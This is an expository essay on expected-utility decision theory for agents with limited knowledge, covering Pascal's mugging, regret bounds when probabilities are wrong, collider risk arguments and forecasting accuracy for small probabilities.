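# Expected-utility reasoning for agents with limited knowledge and unreliable probabilities

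## Expected utility as a standard and as a way of deciding

Expected utility theory is an account of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its acts will lead to. For each act, the agent multiplies how good each possible outcome would be (its utility) by how likely it is (its probability), and adds up the products. The right act is the one with the highest sum. Economists have also used the theory to describe and predict behaviour, with mixed success, since people often choose otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that this record does not settle whether people should choose as the theory recommends. Philosophers mostly argue about that question.

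The argument becomes difficult when the agent resembles a person. People know little, have minutes or days to think, and often assign the wrong probabilities. Most of these errors do modest damage, but the damage can be unlimited when an enormous gain or loss has a tiny probability, because a small error in that probability can then greatly change the expected utility.

### The definition, with an umbrella

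For an act A, the expected utility is

EU(A) = P(o₁) × U(o₁) + P(o₂) × U(o₂) + …

where o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, U is the utility of each, and P is its probability if the agent does A. The outcomes of an act, taken together with their probabilities, make up a prospect. Choosing an act means choosing a prospect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the example of a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. She puts the chance of rain at 60%.

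| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The two acts have equal expected utility when the chance of rain is 50%. A walker who wrongly believed the chance was 45% would therefore leave the umbrella, expecting 5.5, although the correct probability of 60% gives only 4. She would lose one unit of expected utility, which decision theorists call regret.

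The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, as well as their order. Suppose the walker minds getting wet less, and her utilities are 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free. She ranks the three outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it. The unit and the zero point are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

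Utility also differs from money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many, so paying 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 can be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. Most decision theorists today treat utility as a measure of preference, and those preferences may be entirely unselfish.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

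Why multiply and add, and not do something else with the numbers? The best-known answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from an agent's preferences between prospects and imposes four conditions on them:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
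- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged.

If the agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its unit and zero point.

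This result shows only that an agent with such preferences chooses *as if* it were maximising expected utility. It does not establish what the agent should value, whether any real agent has such preferences, or how an agent without them should acquire them.

The conditions are demanding. Completeness rules out an agent who cannot say whether an ascetic monk's life holds more good than a happy libertine's, a comparison many reasonable people would decline to make. The probabilities are given as part of the problem, like the odds on a fair roulette wheel. Leonard Savage's later theorem instead derives them from the agent's preferences, under axioms that also force utility to be bounded. Finally, the setting places no limit on calculation. The agent already has a settled preference between every pair of prospects, including pairs that would take a person a year to compare.

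*Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook on decision theory, shows how far real agents are from the ideal agent of expected utility theory. Someone offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds need only say "181 and 457", which follows logically from arithmetic she knows. An agent whose beliefs obeyed the laws of probability would be certain of the answer at once. Storage is as much of a problem as speed, because a robot would need more than two quadrillion entries to record a full set of probabilities and utilities over just 50 independent propositions, unless its designers found shortcuts.

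### Grading a choice and making one

A criterion determines which choice is right, while a procedure is the method an agent uses to reach a choice. Much criticism of expected utility confuses the two. Schwarz replies that the principle of maximising expected utility picks out acts and does not specify the mental process behind them. Nobody walking to buy soap could work out the consequences of everything she could do at any moment, such as turning round, starting to run, checking her laces or humming the national anthem, and the principle does not require her to. A musician who stopped to calculate the value of every possible next note would ruin the performance. Habits, plans and rules of thumb may be efficient ways to arrive at the acts the principle picks out.

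That reply rescues the criterion. It leaves the agent still looking for a procedure, and a reason to trust it.

Paul Weirich extends the expected-utility principle to imperfect agents. Weirich (2008), in *Utility Maximization Generalized*, treats it as a standard for decisions and removes its idealisations one at a time, to cover agents who lack some probabilities and utilities and who are not fully rational. He later compares this approach to physics. Boyle's law relates the pressure and volume of a gas at constant temperature. When the temperature varies, a more general law applies, but volume still has the same tendency to affect pressure. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, likewise begins with an ideal case, an agent who knows everything and thinks without effort, for whom the rational choice is the one with most utility. If the agent lacks full information, it should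 maximise *expected* utility. If thinking also takes effort, the agent still has reason to maximise but may have an excuse for falling short.

He excuses an agent who cannot identify the best option, or whose decision is too trivial to justify searching for it. He also excuses an agent who has no best option, which can happen when utility has no upper limit and for every option there is a better one.

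If an easy method of finding the best option becomes available, an agent who ignores it has less excuse for choosing a worse one. One such method is to evaluate only what differs between the options. A walker deciding whether to take her umbrella can ignore last week's weather, because its value adds the same amount to both options and so doesn't affect their ranking.

Weirich's book *Realistic Decision Theory* (2004) also offers rules, and Adam Morton (2005) picks out two in his review. An agent who makes mistakes but can think without limit should correct the relevant mistakes that it can correct, and then maximise utility. An agent whose thinking is also limited should make a reasonable effort to correct its mistakes, and then maximise utility. The resulting test is that a rational decision maximises utility once the unacceptable mistakes have been removed.

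Morton has three doubts about Weirich's rule. First, maximising might take so much effort that a cruder method does better, in which case an agent following the rule would have to hand control to the cruder method, perhaps for life. Second, the agent might be unable to tell which of its mistakes it can correct and what correcting them would take. Morton remarks that this describes most of us. Third, a first step that is right for an agent who will follow through can be disastrous for one who will not. This last doubt applies well beyond Weirich's rule, because copying part of an ideal plan can leave an agent worse off than ignoring the plan, and an agent cannot check how close it has come to the ideal act without first working out what that act is.

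Morton ends up doubting that we should be looking for rules. He observes that there are principles for weighing evidence, but few philosophers think they add up to rules for what to believe, and decision may be no different. *The End of Decision Theory* gives up on guidance altogether. It defends the view that the theory describes idealised deciders to help explain real behaviour, and that we should not try to be more like them, because much of what the essay calls ideal makes sense only given the differences between them and us. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, is more relaxed. It recommends treating the theory as a method and, where the utility function is unknown, trying several plausible ones and comparing the results.

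The relaxed attitude seems better for ordinary problems, where a handful of plausible inputs will often lead to the same choice. It helps least when they lead to very different choices, as they do with tiny probabilities of vast outcomes.

### Thinking has a price

The British statistician I. J. Good included the time and effort of thinking in expected-utility theory itself. He distinguished type I rationality, which is maximising expected utility as if thinking took neither, from type II rationality, which is maximising it after counting both.

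Suppose turning left is worth 10 and turning right is worth 8. An ideal agent already knows this and turns left, so calculating would only waste time. A real agent that has no idea which is better, and tosses a coin, can expect 9. If calculating would reveal the answer but reduce the payoff by 0.5, the agent would end up with 9.5, so it should calculate. If calculating would reduce the payoff by 2, it should toss the coin. If turning right were worth 9.9, the agent should toss the coin even if calculating would reduce the payoff by only 0.1, because it could already expect 9.95 from the coin.

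Delay alone can make a decision useless. An essay on Edge, an online science magazine, gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car, who can be saved only if someone decides to pull her clear within a few seconds. The essay recommends bounded optimality, a standard from artificial intelligence research, which an agent meets if it runs the best program that its time and computing power allow.

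An agent that takes the time and effort of thinking into account must decide how long to think. To do that, it must estimate what further thinking would be worth, but the estimate also takes thought, so the agent must decide how long to think about the estimate too. Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, calls this the regress problem. In practice, an agent ends the regress by adopting a rule at some level without calculating whether to adopt it. The rule then needs a defence, and the natural one is that agents who follow it do well. Jesse Clifton and a co-author, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubt that this defence is enough. They find no interpretation of "good performance" that respects an agent's final goals and also gives it much guidance on its own.

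One popular rule is to spend more effort on a decision when more is at stake. This is sensible for buying a house, but less safe when the estimate of the stakes is doubtful, because anyone who can inflate the estimate can take up as much of the agent's time as they like.

### Probabilities that are beliefs, and utilities without a limit

The walker's 60% may be an objective chance, as with dice. It may be her credence, which is her degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Or it may be the evidential probability, which is the figure her evidence supports, whether or not she has worked it out. For real agents, credence and evidential probability regularly differ.

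Calibration is one check on credences. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 10% happen about 10% of the time, those to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

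The check also becomes less useful as probabilities shrink. Someone who made ten forecasts a day for fifty years would make about 182,500. If she gave every event a chance of one in a million, and each was actually ten times as likely, she should expect fewer than two to occur. She would have roughly one chance in six of seeing none, so her record could look perfect despite the tenfold error. No track record is possible for credences of one in a quadrillion, so any confidence an agent has in them must come from somewhere else.

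The other distinction is between bounded and unbounded utility functions. The values of a bounded function all lie between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum, while an unbounded function lacks at least one of these limits. An unbounded function need not assign an infinite value to anything. For example, if an agent counts one unit of utility for each happy year of life, there is no largest value, because another year always adds one unit, but every life, however long, still gets a finite value.

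Now let the utility of n happy years be n/(n + 100). A hundred years are worth 0.5, nine hundred are worth 0.9, and no length of life reaches 1. More years are still better, but the ceiling limits how much the future can add. The difference between the two agents is real, because changing the unit or zero point of a utility scale can move a ceiling but cannot create or remove one.

### The St Petersburg game

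A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss the player wins $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on, the prize doubling each time. The chance that the game ends on toss n is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is then $2ⁿ, so every possible length of game contributes exactly one dollar to the expected payoff:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The expected payoff of the St. Petersburg game is infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone who maximised expected money would therefore pay any price to play once. Yet 31 plays in 32 return $32 or less, and the rest of the expected payoff comes from rare long runs of tosses.

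One can fairly object that no bank could pay every possible prize. If the bank can pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the expected payoff drops from infinity to $41. This resolves the puzzle for a real casino, but the puzzle about rational preference remains, because one can still ask how an agent would value the game if all the prizes were available.

Bernoulli answered that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth the same as $4 for certain. But the logarithm has no upper bound, so larger prizes can make the expected utility infinite again, as happens if toss n pays 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ. Some schedule of prizes will do this for any utility function with no upper bound, given a rich enough supply of outcomes.

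### Pascal's mugging

In the second case, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. This case involves no infinite sum or coin.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 raised to the 27th power, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with that many 3s. 3^^^^3 is far larger still. The threat is almost certainly empty. But even if the probability that it is real were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill a Bible and then a 1, multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability would still give, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3. If each death counts equally, with no limit on the total, the expected loss from refusing far outweighs five dollars.

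Yudkowsky argues that one respectable method of assigning probabilities, Solomonoff induction, does not make them small enough to offset the number of victims. Solomonoff induction formalizes the preference for simple explanations by halving a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Huge numbers can have very short descriptions. Adding another arrow to a number written in up-arrow notation lengthens the program by only a few bits, so the probability falls by a modest factor while the number of victims grows by far more.

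He distinguishes this from Pascal's original wager, in which belief in God promises an infinite reward. One can answer Pascal that countless possible gods offer infinite rewards for opposite conduct, and that infinities of the same size cancel. Finite stakes do not cancel so easily. Readers of the post objected that paying might just as well cause the deaths as prevent them. This objection works only if the two probabilities are almost exactly equal, because even a tiny difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, decides the matter. One reader argued that they do differ, since people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. Another replied that this may not be true of someone who claims to be a being from outside the universe. A third worried that if the agent had a policy of paying, anyone who learned of it could control the agent by naming a big enough number.

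Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. He worried about an artificial agent built to calculate in this way, without the instinct that leads a person to laugh and walk on.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom recast the story in 2009 as a short dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, with a promise in place of the threat. The mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he offers to come back with a reward if Pascal hands over his wallet. He asks how unlikely Pascal thinks this is, then names a reward large enough to make up for the low probability. If Pascal's credence is one in a quadrillion, a reward worth a hundred quadrillion wallets gives an expected return of a hundred wallets. If his credence were lower, the mugger would promise more.

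The St Petersburg game challenges expected utility as a criterion, since its probabilities are exact and the problem comes entirely from adding up utilities without a limit. Pascal's mugging also challenges expected utility as a decision procedure, since an agent arrives at "one in a quadrillion" by some fallible method and then relies on it entirely. Which procedures would protect such an agent from catastrophic mistakes, and how many good opportunities would it miss by following them? Can an agent that follows one of them keep an unbounded utility function, or is it safe only if its utility function is bounded?

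## How errors in probabilities turn into bad decisions

The walker who mistook a 60% chance of rain for 45% lost one unit of expected utility. Pascal can lose his wallet because of an error in the fifteenth decimal place of a probability, since that error is multiplied by a much larger utility.

### A limit on the damage

Suppose that the agent's probability for any event, given any act, differs from the correct one by at most δ. If the correct probability is 0.30, the agent's lies between 0.30 − δ and 0.30 + δ. An event can be any group of outcomes, so many small errors in the same direction cannot add up to more than δ. Suppose also that the best possible outcome is worth R more than the worst.

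The agent's expected utility for any act is then wrong by at most δR. To see why, put the worst outcome at 0 and the best at R. One way to calculate expected utility is to go up the scale from 0 to R and add up, at every level t, the probability that the outcome is worth more than t:

EU(A) = ∫₀ᴿ P(U > t) dt

The agent's probability is off by at most δ at each level. The levels span a range of R, so the total is off by at most δ × R.

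Regret can be twice as large, because the agent may overrate the act it chooses and underrate the act it should have chosen. Call the chosen act A and the best act A*. The agent chose A, so A looked at least as good to it as A*, and therefore

true EU(A*) ≤ estimated EU(A*) + δR ≤ estimated EU(A) + δR ≤ true EU(A) + 2δR

With R = 100 and δ = 0.01, the agent loses at most 2, and it can lose exactly that much. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time, and the agent must choose between a bet that pays 100 on heads and one that pays 100 on tails. An agent who believes the coin is fair values the bets equally and may take tails, which is worth 49, when heads is worth 51.

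Most errors lose less utility than the bound allows. The walker's utilities had a range of 10 and her error was 0.15, so the bound allowed a loss of 3, but she lost only 1. Had she put the chance of rain at 52%, she would have lost nothing, because she takes the umbrella at any figure above 50%. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968), in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, examined a method in which the decision-maker works out how far her probabilities would have to move before a different act became the best one. A walker who is unsure of her 60% can use it to find that her estimate could be almost ten points too high without changing what she should do. This margin is far smaller for large, improbable prizes. If an agent can give up 5 units of utility for a chance at 10¹², it should do so at any probability above 5 × 10⁻¹², and it cannot determine by introspection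 whether its credence should be just above or just below that figure.

A bounded utility function guarantees a limit on regret, but when R is huge, that limit may be far too high to protect anyone. Suppose an agent counts each death as a loss of 1, and the worst outcome it considers is the death of eight billion people. With δ = 0.01, its regret could reach 160 million deaths. To guarantee a regret of less than one death, it would need every probability to be right to within about 6 in 100 billion.

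An agent that picks the act with the highest estimated expected utility will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, so the errors don't cancel out over many choices. Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse.

### What happens when utility has no limit

If utility has no maximum, small errors in probability no longer guarantee small regret. Suppose an act is really worth nothing, but an agent wrongly assigns a probability of 10⁻⁹ to its producing an outcome worth 10¹². This error adds 1,000 to the act's expected utility, so the agent would choose it over a certain 900, even though none of the agent's probabilities is off by more than one in a billion. If the outcome were worth 10¹⁵, the error would add a million. For any δ above zero, a large enough outcome can make the regret arbitrarily large. More careful estimation makes such errors rarer or smaller, but never small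 enough to guarantee a limit on regret. A cap on utility would restore the guarantee, though it has drawbacks of its own.

The opposite mistake is equally dangerous. An agent that overlooks a real one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10¹² units of utility undervalues caution by the same 1,000 units. Agents that discount small probabilities accept this risk deliberately.

In *Stable Decision Problems*, Kadane and Chuang (1978) observe that people who write down their probabilities and losses mean them only approximately. They call a decision problem strongly stable if the extra loss from acting on approximations shrinks to zero as the approximations approach the true probabilities and losses, however they do so. If the loss function is bounded and changes continuously with the unknown quantity, the problem is strongly stable whatever the agent's opinion about that quantity. Under squared-error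 loss, which is the square of the distance between the estimate and the true value, the problem is not strongly stable for any opinion when the unknown quantity can be any real number.

Kadane and Chuang's 1976 report of the same title contains the counterexample. Suppose a woman has to estimate an unknown number, and her loss is the square of her error. Her best estimate is the number's average under her probabilities, which is 0. The correct probabilities match hers except for an extra 1/n chance that the number is n. This raises the correct average by n × 1/n = 1, so the best estimate is 1, and answering 0 adds 1 to her expected loss. When n is a million, her probability for every event is within one millionth of the correct one, but the extra loss is still 1. If the remote value were 1,000 times n, the extra loss would be a million.

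A loss function can be unbounded and still be stable. Kadane and Chuang prove that absolute error, the distance between the estimate and the true number, is strongly stable for every opinion that gives some estimate a finite expected loss. Suppose the true number is a million. Moving the estimate from 0 to 1 reduces the absolute error by 1, but reduces the squared error by 1,999,999. So the size of the outcomes matters less than how much the choice between acts changes them.

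The regret bound can take this into account. If the agent's choice does not affect which state of the world obtains, regret is at most δ multiplied by the range of the *difference* between the two acts' utilities across the states. An agent that cares without limit about the number of happy people in the universe can therefore still safely decide whether to take an umbrella, provided the umbrella doesn't affect that number. Weirich's advice to evaluate only what differs between the options protects the agent here, as well as saving effort. But the protection fails if the agent assigns even a slight chance to the umbrella having vast consequences, and the mugger's speech is meant to convince the agent that such a chance exists.

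In Kadane and Chuang's setting, even a bounded loss can be unstable if it has a jump. Suppose a bridge holds ten tonnes and collapses under anything more. An engineer who is sure that a lorry weighs exactly ten tonnes sends it across, but it weighs ten tonnes and a gram, so the bridge collapses. Her opinion was almost perfect by Kadane and Chuang's measure, because she was only a gram off, but it was as wrong as possible by the measure behind the 2δR bound, because she gave "more than ten tonnes" a probability of 0 when the correct probability was 1. The bound still holds, but it is useless to her because δ = 1.

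### The chance that the argument is wrong

Nobody estimates a probability of one in a billion by feel. Such figures usually come from a calculation, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk holds only if the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument in a safety report is sound. The report gives P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader needs P(X), and

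P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 10⁻³ chance of being flawed, and she puts the risk at 10⁻³ if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶, to her overall estimate, while the report's own figure adds just under 10⁻⁹. Her total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. It would still be about one in a million if the report had given a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰. If the report had given 10%, accounting for a possible flaw would have made no noticeable difference.

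Someone who takes the 10⁻⁹ at face value makes an absolute error of about one in a million. If utilities span a range of 100, that error can reduce expected utility by at most 0.0002. If the lives of 6.5 billion people are at stake, the world population in Ord and colleagues' calculation, the same error amounts to about 6,500 expected deaths.

Ord and colleagues look for failures of scientific arguments in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because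 one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues use proxies to estimate error rates. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, and a statistical model suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, with lives at stake, get the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2% of drug administrations. Ord and colleagues suppose that risk analysts do better at arithmetic, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription.

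Given these rates, 10⁻³ looks like a modest guess for P(not A). The rates are weaker evidence for the product that the formula needs, which is P(not A) multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Most rounding errors do not change a paper's conclusion, and counting more trivial faults as flaws lowers the probability of catastrophe given a flaw. A reader who combines a high flaw rate based on transcription errors with a probability of catastrophe suited to a fatal flaw will overstate the danger.

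### Two colliders

Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, some people worried that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The key safety analysis put the chance below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation, based on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without visible disaster. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake, which is more than a million times that bound.

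In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a real flaw in the argument that it was safe. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year, so the conclusion still held. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' point that experts easily overlook flaws, but it also supports the suspicion that many flaws are harmless.

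The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a similar fear about black holes. Physicists published no probability for it, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main safety analysis, gave a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. No physical argument deserves that much trust. Ord and colleagues instead ask what one would have to believe for the risk to be acceptable. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability must stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 contains a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error must then be below 0.15%. They see no basis for claiming a figure that low without further argument.

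"Probing the Improbable" praises the Geneva analysis for relying on three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. The first is that black holes of this kind should evaporate. The second is that if they do not evaporate, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have produced them in detectable ways. The third is that if they can shed their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Real arguments about one subject share assumptions, so the true gain is smaller, but this is still the best way anyone has suggested to lower P(not A), the probability that the argument is unsound.

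One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the probability of catastrophe as raise it. Ord and colleagues answer that a calculated figure of 10⁻⁹ is so close to zero that nearly every alternative is higher. Another objection is that the formula applies to their own paper. They accept this, and show that someone who is 90% sure the paper is wrong should still raise their estimate from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷.

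The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that expected-utility reasoning might forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. One reply is that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks balance. This is good enough when the stakes are the size of the Earth's population, because a difference of 10⁻¹⁵ between the two probabilities is then worth only a few millionths of a life. If the stakes have no limit, the same difference can determine the decision, which is why the similar reply to Pascal's mugger did not work.

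### What forecasting records show

Many decisions rest on judgement, without any calculation. Psychologists and political scientists have long reported that people are overconfident in their beliefs and that experts often struggle to beat simple algorithms. The record of the last fifteen years is more encouraging, at least for probabilities of ordinary size.

Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the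 outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it occurs and 0.36 if it does not. Forecasters averaged 0.153 overall, while the "superforecasters", the top 2% in each year, averaged 0.093. The superforecasters generally stayed ahead in later years, which luck would not explain.

The tournament provides limited evidence about remote possibilities because its forecasts looked ahead 76 days on average, and 19% of them were exactly 0% or 100%. In most forecasting contests, a person who writes 0% to mean "very unlikely" lowers their score only slightly. But an agent that used the same number to calculate expected utility would multiply the outcome's utility by zero, however terrible the outcome was.

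Longer forecasts exist, but they take a long time to check. *Long range subjective probability* returns to questions the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in 1988 and 1997 about whether countries' borders or nuclear status would change. The last of them could not be settled until 2022. These topics were chosen because they change slowly, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting so far ahead.

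The largest attempt to collect forecasts of extreme events is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and superforecasters for the probability of various threats to humanity's existence and paid them to persuade one another. The specialists were more pessimistic, and neither group changed its estimates much after four months of argument. If both groups were approaching a probability that the evidence supports, their estimates would probably have moved closer together.

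Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025, and finds superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But simple rules, such as predicting no change, also did well, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Accuracy on the short-run questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk, so the scores give no reason to prefer the optimists or the pessimists.

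Scoring is inherently poor at distinguishing between very small probabilities when the event does not happen. If one forecaster gave such an event a probability of 0.1% and another gave it 0.00001%, their Brier scores would differ by only about one millionth, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000.

The way a question is asked can change the probability people give. A member of the Institute's staff, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wrote that the team had been surprised by how much answers in a survey of the public depended on whether people responded in odds or in probabilities. The commenter expected tournament participants to be less susceptible, and added that forecasting low probabilities was "very little studied". People also tend to ignore a remote possibility until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight. An agent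 that treats its own tiny credences as data should worry that they depend on how the question came up.

### Three million trials for one in a million

Better studies would help with some of this. They cannot help with the smallest probabilities, because of how little a clean record proves.

Suppose an event has the same probability p on every trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A statistician who wants 95% confidence rules out every value of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely, so the highest value she cannot rule out satisfies

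(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 trials without an event, the rate could still be about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without an event, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion. If each trial is a year, three million trials would take about ten times as long as our species has existed.

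If the imaginary forecaster assigned a one-in-a-million chance to each of 182,500 events and none occurred, this record would show only that the average rate was below about 1 in 61,000. Ten safe years at a collider are not enough by themselves to exclude a 25% chance of disaster per year, and if a disaster had happened, nobody would be left to record it. The cosmic-ray argument is so valuable because it draws on an enormous number of trials that have already occurred in nature.

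A small probability is much easier to refute than to confirm. If an event with a stated chance of one in a billion happens even once, the natural conclusion is that the stated chance was wrong. This doesn't help when the event is a catastrophe, because the agent wanted to avoid the event that refutes the probability.

Small probabilities can sometimes be calculated rather than guessed. Lottery operators calculate odds of less than one in a million and stay in business, because they built the machine and know how it works. Engineers can multiply the failure rates of separate parts. If three safety devices each fail once in a thousand uses, and fail independently, all three will fail together once in a billion uses. A few thousand trials can test each device's failure rate, but they don't confirm that the failures are independent. If a power cut that disables all three has a one-in-a-million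 chance of happening during a use, the one-in-a-billion figure is too low by a factor of about a thousand. The error comes from assuming independence, as Ord and colleagues' formula would lead one to expect.

Checking predictions of events that are extreme but not unheard of can partly substitute for direct testing. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes ways to check whether a forecaster's distribution makes extreme outcomes too rare or too common. Ord and colleagues similarly suggest that when a model of the greatest disasters also predicts smaller ones, those predictions should be compared with the record. Such checks catch bad models, but they cannot confirm that a model is good beyond the range of the data, because the largest disasters may have causes that the small ones lack.

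### Whether to round

Expressing probabilities in words can mislead decision-makers, though rougher figures may suit people who cannot tell one in a million from one in ten million. American intelligence agencies have long preferred words to numbers, arguing that world politics does not permit precision. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report took this phrase to mean "not too good", but Kennedy found it encouraging.

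Friedman and colleagues tested the case for vagueness by rounding the tournament's forecasts after the fact. With three steps, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then compared the Brier scores on each question before and after. The average worsening was:

| Forecasters | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
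| Trained groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original scores were so low. On the median question they lost 10%, 55% and 142%. Still, rounding made every group less accurate on average, and the best forecasters most of all. People could not have known that an event was 12% likely and not 13%, but their unreliable sense of the difference was still right more often than not.

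The results are less uniform at the bottom of the scale, where they matter most for remote risks. Rounding every forecast between 0 and 14% to the middle of that band made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average. For forecasters as a whole, it made the average score 3.4% worse but the median 0.5% better. Under a logarithmic score, which severely penalizes confident mistakes, the rounded forecasts had both a better average and a better median than the originals. Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The superforecasters' results support that claim, but I would be more cautious about applying it to other forecasters.

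Part of the explanation is that rounding has two effects in the lowest band. It discards detail, which makes forecasts less accurate, and it raises a forecast of 1% to about 7%, which helps anyone who was overconfident. An agent could get the second effect without the first by moving its extreme estimates towards the middle while keeping them in order. It can also report how firm an estimate is, for instance by saying that the estimate is 12% but that another five hours of research might move it by six points. This preserves the detail while warning whoever uses the estimate that it could change.

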